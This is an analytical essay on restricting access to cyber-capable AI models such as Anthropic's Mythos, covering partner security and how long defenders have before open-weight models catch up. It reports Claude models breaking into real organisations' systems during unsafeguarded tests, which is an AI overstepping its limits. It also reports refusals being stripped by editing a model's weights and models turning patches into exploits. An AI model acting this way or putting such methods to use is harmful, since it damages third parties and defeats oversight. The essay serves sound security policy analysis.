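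Anthropic confirmed less than this. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) quotes the company saying it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, which would be more serious. Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed that claim, published the result of its investigation, or announced a change in response.

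This was the table's dishonest employee case, with a contractor in place of the employee. Anthropic hosted the model, so it could in principle have ended the access at once, but only if it noticed. Fortune reported that the group was still using the model when the story came out. A group that wanted exploits instead of websites would have had plenty of time to collect them.

Another partner failure, which became public in July, involved no human attacker. The testing firm Irregular was running cybersecurity tests for Anthropic on machines that it had accidentally left connected to the internet. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that three Claude models, including Mythos 5, broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. Code that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems. The tests lacked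 the classifiers and monitoring that protect public models, and Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that the company promised to monitor test transcripts more closely and check its testing partners' infrastructure more strictly. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions. The table does not cover an honest partner's mistake, but a restricted model running without its usual safeguards can cause harm even if nobody steals anything.

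TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that in October, AI agents from the start-up Cathedral reached a limited set of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems through third-party business software. Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity, that it cut off access the same day, and that nobody reached its source code or model weights. This is mildly encouraging evidence that Anthropic keeps its weights separate from its office systems. But Cathedral reported its results through Anthropic's bug bounty programme, and a thief who wanted the weights might have kept going.

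Resellers are a plausible weak point, although no public case seems to involve one giving outsiders access to a restricted model. Anthropic warns investors that how it verifies customers depends on the channel they use, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

There seems to be no confirmed theft of the weights of a restricted model such as Mythos, but other leading models have leaked. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak by 2024, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cited reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

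### Should partners get the weights?

A partner such as a hospital might have good reasons to want its own copy of a restricted model. It may not want to send another company a description of flaws it hasn't fixed. A foreign hospital may also worry about losing access, because a US government letter cut off Mythos 5 in a day. A copy on the hospital's own machines would solve both problems.

It would also remove most of the developer's control. Magic, which builds coding models, acknowledges in its policy, as summarised by METR, that refusal training and monitoring generally work only while the company has secure possession of its models.

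The risk calculated earlier is much more serious when partners hold the weights. If each of 200 partners has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is 87%. If every compromise exposes the weights, that is also the yearly chance of a permanent leak. More people could also copy the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a developer should give at most a few dozen people access to its weights, though others thought this unnecessary. Two administrators at each of 200 partners would add 400 people.

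Confidential computing is a possible compromise. The partner keeps the machine, but the weights stay encrypted except inside protected hardware, so even the partner shouldn't be able to read them. RAND's experts strongly supported the idea in 2024 but did not consider it ready for production. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps, including that commercial chipmakers don't promise protection against physical attacks. That gap is serious here because a dishonest partner would have physical access to the machine.

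The developer can also make hosting easier to accept. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. The hospital could use a hosted model without Anthropic keeping its prompts. But if someone stole the hospital's account, Anthropic might find it harder to work out what the thief had taken.

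Hosted access is the better choice for most partners, because an occasional outage is easier for them to tolerate than a permanent leak would be for the public. A partner that has to work on an isolated network is harder to serve this way. The developer could give it a small distilled model with only the skill it needs, so that a theft would expose one restricted skill instead of all of them. This works only if the distillation leaves the other skills out.

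## How much time does restricted access buy?

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, which probably gave them at least four months before anyone could download a model that wrote exploits about as well. The makers of Firefox used that time to fix hundreds of flaws. The delay helped much less for organisations that install patches slowly or had to wait for access. A delay of that length would probably do very little to protect against a dangerous virus.

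### The argument for a head start

Current models find software flaws faster than people can fix them. If everyone got a better model on the same day, attackers could exploit the flaws it found while software makers were still testing their patches. If defenders get the model first, they can fix some of those flaws before attackers learn about them. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares this early access to a quarantine, which gives people more time without curing the disease.

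For one flaw in one system, the head start is long enough if:

L > F + P + I

L is the lag between the day defenders get the model and the day attackers can freely use a comparable one. F is the time defenders take to find the flaw, P is the time it takes to write and test a patch, and I is the time until the system's owner installs it. A bad patch can break a working system, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did at many airports in 2024, so administrators test patches before installing them, which can slow installation.

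The benefit can outlast the lag, because attackers can't exploit a flaw that everyone has patched, whatever model they use. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, writes in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". But new flaws will keep appearing. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites some experts' warning that AI introduces new vulnerabilities in over 10% of the code it writes.

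### How far behind are open-weight models?

Nobody knows L in advance, so researchers estimate it from how long earlier open-weight models took to catch up. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, May 2026) compared models on an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI. Since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on average, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

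General ability is only a rough guide to hacking skill, which the UK AI Security Institute tested directly. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that open-weight models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a compiled program does. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of them has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

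AISI gives the network results less weight because it had fewer of these simulations, and they had no active defenders. It also warns that it could not use its results to predict whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview, one of the largest jumps it had seen.

Several later estimates use other measures. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports a Mozilla estimate based on the length of task a model can complete. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a cyber version of Epoch's index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores, and gives 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

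| Date of estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

The cyber estimates are mostly longer than the general ones. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports another cyber estimate, 5.7 months, from the firm Lyptus Research. A headline that puts open models three or four months behind may therefore understate how long defenders have. But most of the measurements are shorter than the eight months or so that Ee and Kraprayoon assumed when they made their case in June.

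The largest open models are also hard to run. Kimi K3 is about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a set-up for it with at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leader on a widely used index. The hardware requirements may slow an amateur, but a criminal can rent the hardware or use a hosted copy. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6.

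80,000 Hours cites an estimate that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models, so better defences against this kind of copying might lengthen the lag.

### Has one of them caught up with Mythos Preview?

An open-weight model has come very close to Mythos Preview on at least one test of exploit writing. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Anthropic later tested the model on ExploitBench. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance.

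Anthropic has a commercial interest in making open models look dangerous. But the result also makes Anthropic's own restricted model look less special, and others can repeat the test because GLM-5.3's weights are public.

The result is less dramatic on Epoch's wider cyber index, where Lee and Barry put GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the best closed models. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so this estimate matches it with models from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The model may be better at some cyber tasks than others. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained it to find vulnerabilities.

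Other open models haven't come as close. A month before GLM-5.3's weights came out, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the latest frontier models. So the partners' head start lasted between four and five months if ExploitBench is the better guide, and longer if Epoch's index is.

Z.ai also gave defenders a short head start. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company planned to share GLM-5.3 with selected partners first, publish it about two weeks later, and limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. The weights came out 11 days after the announcement. That left very little time to find vulnerabilities, write patches and install them, and a limit on sensitive functions can't be enforced once people can alter the weights. Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's refusals by altering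 its weights, and it could still do most of its normal work.

### What partners did with the time

Some of the best evidence comes from Mozilla, because its developers have to decide whether a reported flaw is real and then fix it. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla counted 423 security bugs fixed in April, after it gained access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, or 30 a month.

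Mythos Preview was only one cause of that jump. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits the developers' improved techniques for steering models and filtering out false alarms. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6, an unrestricted model, had already found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in February, more than all sources combined had reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 as high-severity. Some of April's fixes would probably have come eventually without the restricted model.

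Anthropic's total for Mythos Preview, more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities found by late May, covers much more software but is weaker evidence that anyone is safer. Finding a vulnerability doesn't protect users until a maintainer has confirmed it, written a patch and got the patch to them. There is even less public evidence about what OpenAI's partners have fixed.

By the autumn, the number of flaws had itself become a problem. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes "Black October", a wave of critical disclosures that strained the people who respond to security incidents. He thinks this looks like the system working, since more people and money are going into patching. That may be true of well-staffed software companies, but a hospital with two IT administrators has to install all the same patches.

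### A worked example

We can use Mozilla's figures to put rough numbers into the inequality. Suppose L is 4.5 months, roughly the time from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Suppose also that finding and patching together take one month, since Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in a month.

Installation time is harder to estimate. Mozilla normally keeps the details of a bug private for several months after it ships the fix, because some users are slow to update. The table uses three months for those users. The other installation times are assumptions.

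| System | Find and patch | Install | Total | Done before attackers catch up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, prompt update | 1 month | A few days | About 1 month | Yes |
| Firefox, late update | 1 month | 3 months | 4 months | Yes, just |
| Hospital server with two maintenance dates a year | 1 month | Up to 6 months | Up to 7 months | Only if a date comes soon |
| Medical device that nobody can patch | 1 month | Never | No end | No |

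With a lag of 93 days, the late Firefox users would miss the deadline too. With Epoch's six or seven months, they would have plenty of time, and the hospital server would be safe in most cases. The hospital can also shorten its installation time without asking an AI company, and cutting it by two months would help as much as lengthening the lag by two months.

The example also assumes that the patient records software gets the same attention as Firefox. If its maker isn't a partner and nobody looks for its flaws, F could be longer than the head start.

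### When a patch gives away the flaw

Once a patch is released, attackers can see which code changed, work out what the flaw was, and attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. This used to require scarce specialists. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits from 8 of them. It also produced 8 exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, and each gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

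Open-weight models can now do some of this work. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model produced one-click exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Kumari describes a test by Anthropic in which the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined a recently disclosed Chrome flaw with another known one. The test took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40.

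A fix that Mozilla published in April therefore had about four months to reach users before anyone could run GLM-5.3 on it. By October, anyone could run the model on a new fix as soon as it was published. Users now need to install a new patch before an attacker builds the exploit, and building it may take less than a day. Keeping bug reports private also helps less if a model can infer the flaw from the change in the code.

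The personal blog post *a year to fix security*, by jyn, argues that frontier models have made finding and fixing flaws fast, and that deploying the fixes is the hard part that remains. People who install patches slowly could even end up worse off when defenders find more flaws, because each patch points attackers to the flaw it fixes.

### Why a few months may buy little in biology

The inequality looks much worse for biology. The first widely used Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. That was exceptionally fast, and many people waited much longer for a dose. A lag of four to seven months would have ended before the vaccines were authorised. AISI also points out that the cyber measurements do not show what the lag is in biology.

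Defenders also have less to work on in advance. Mozilla can patch a flaw that nobody has exploited, but a health service can't vaccinate people against a virus that someone might design next year. Defenders can still prepare in more general ways, such as stockpiling masks, improving ventilation and getting DNA manufacturers to screen orders. Most of this takes years, though stricter screening could come sooner because fewer organisations have to act.

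The attacker is slower too. Someone with a working exploit can use it immediately, whereas someone with a design for a virus still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. If turning the design into a virus takes A months, defenders have L + A months to prepare. A may be short for a skilled group with a laboratory, and so long for an amateur that the model's advice makes little difference.

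Ee and Kraprayoon expect head starts to matter in other fields, including biology, and think the dynamics will be similar despite differences in speed. Speed seems to matter more than they think. A browser maker can finish most of its urgent work in a few months, while a country preparing for a pandemic would hardly have started in that time. Restriction in biology therefore makes more sense as a lasting barrier than as a head start. Such a barrier is conceivable because data filtering suits biology better than it suits exploit writing, but it would fail permanently if one developer published a capable open-weight model without the filtering.

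### Widening access before the lag runs out

Restriction also delays most defenders. If an organisation has to wait W months for access, it needs:

L > W + F + P + I

The hospital was outside Project Glasswing, so it could not apply for a Mythos model through Anthropic's verification programme until 6 October, about six months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for six weeks by then. If GLM-5.3 is comparable to Mythos Preview, the hospital's W was longer than L, so it had no head start. Both the hospital and the criminal could have downloaded GLM-5.3, the hospital to test its workaround.

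Supporters of restricted access can reply that the hospital still gets the fixes that partners such as Mozilla make. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest choosing early partners partly for their ability to protect many others, as cloud companies and firms that run security for many customers can. They would also prioritise organisations whose failure would do the most harm, such as power and water suppliers.

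This does little to answer the objection that attackers only need one unpatched system. Many small organisations have been safe mainly because human attackers were scarce and had better targets. As AI reduces the effort an attack takes, attackers can go after small targets too. A head start that leads to patches on 95% of systems still prevents a lot of harm, but the remaining 5% may be more likely to be attacked than before.

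For those organisations, Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for tools that fit hospitals and utilities, test them on simulated networks, and send engineers to install them. The American programme UPGRADE is already spending more than $40 million to find and patch vulnerabilities in hospitals. CSIS also calls for public money for small businesses, local utilities and open-source projects. But it concedes that the strongest results from AI-enabled defence so far come from pilots and other controlled settings, so building these tools may take longer than the lag.

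Ee and Kraprayoon use China's experience with Covid-19 as a warning. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years, but many people died when the controls ended, because the vaccines were weaker than Western ones and too few vulnerable old people had taken them. Restricting a model could fail in the same way if only the best-protected companies use the extra time to prepare.

A developer could avoid some of this by planning each wider release around the expected lag before open-weight models catch up. With a lag of four to seven months, it might begin with the maintainers of widely used software and admit hospitals and utilities within a month or two, while there is still time to install patches. Adding partners also creates more accounts that could leak. This risk matters less once an open-weight model catches up, because a stolen login to Mythos Preview is little use to someone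 who can download an equally capable model. The case for restriction is then much stronger for newer models such as GPT-6 Cyber than for Mythos Preview.
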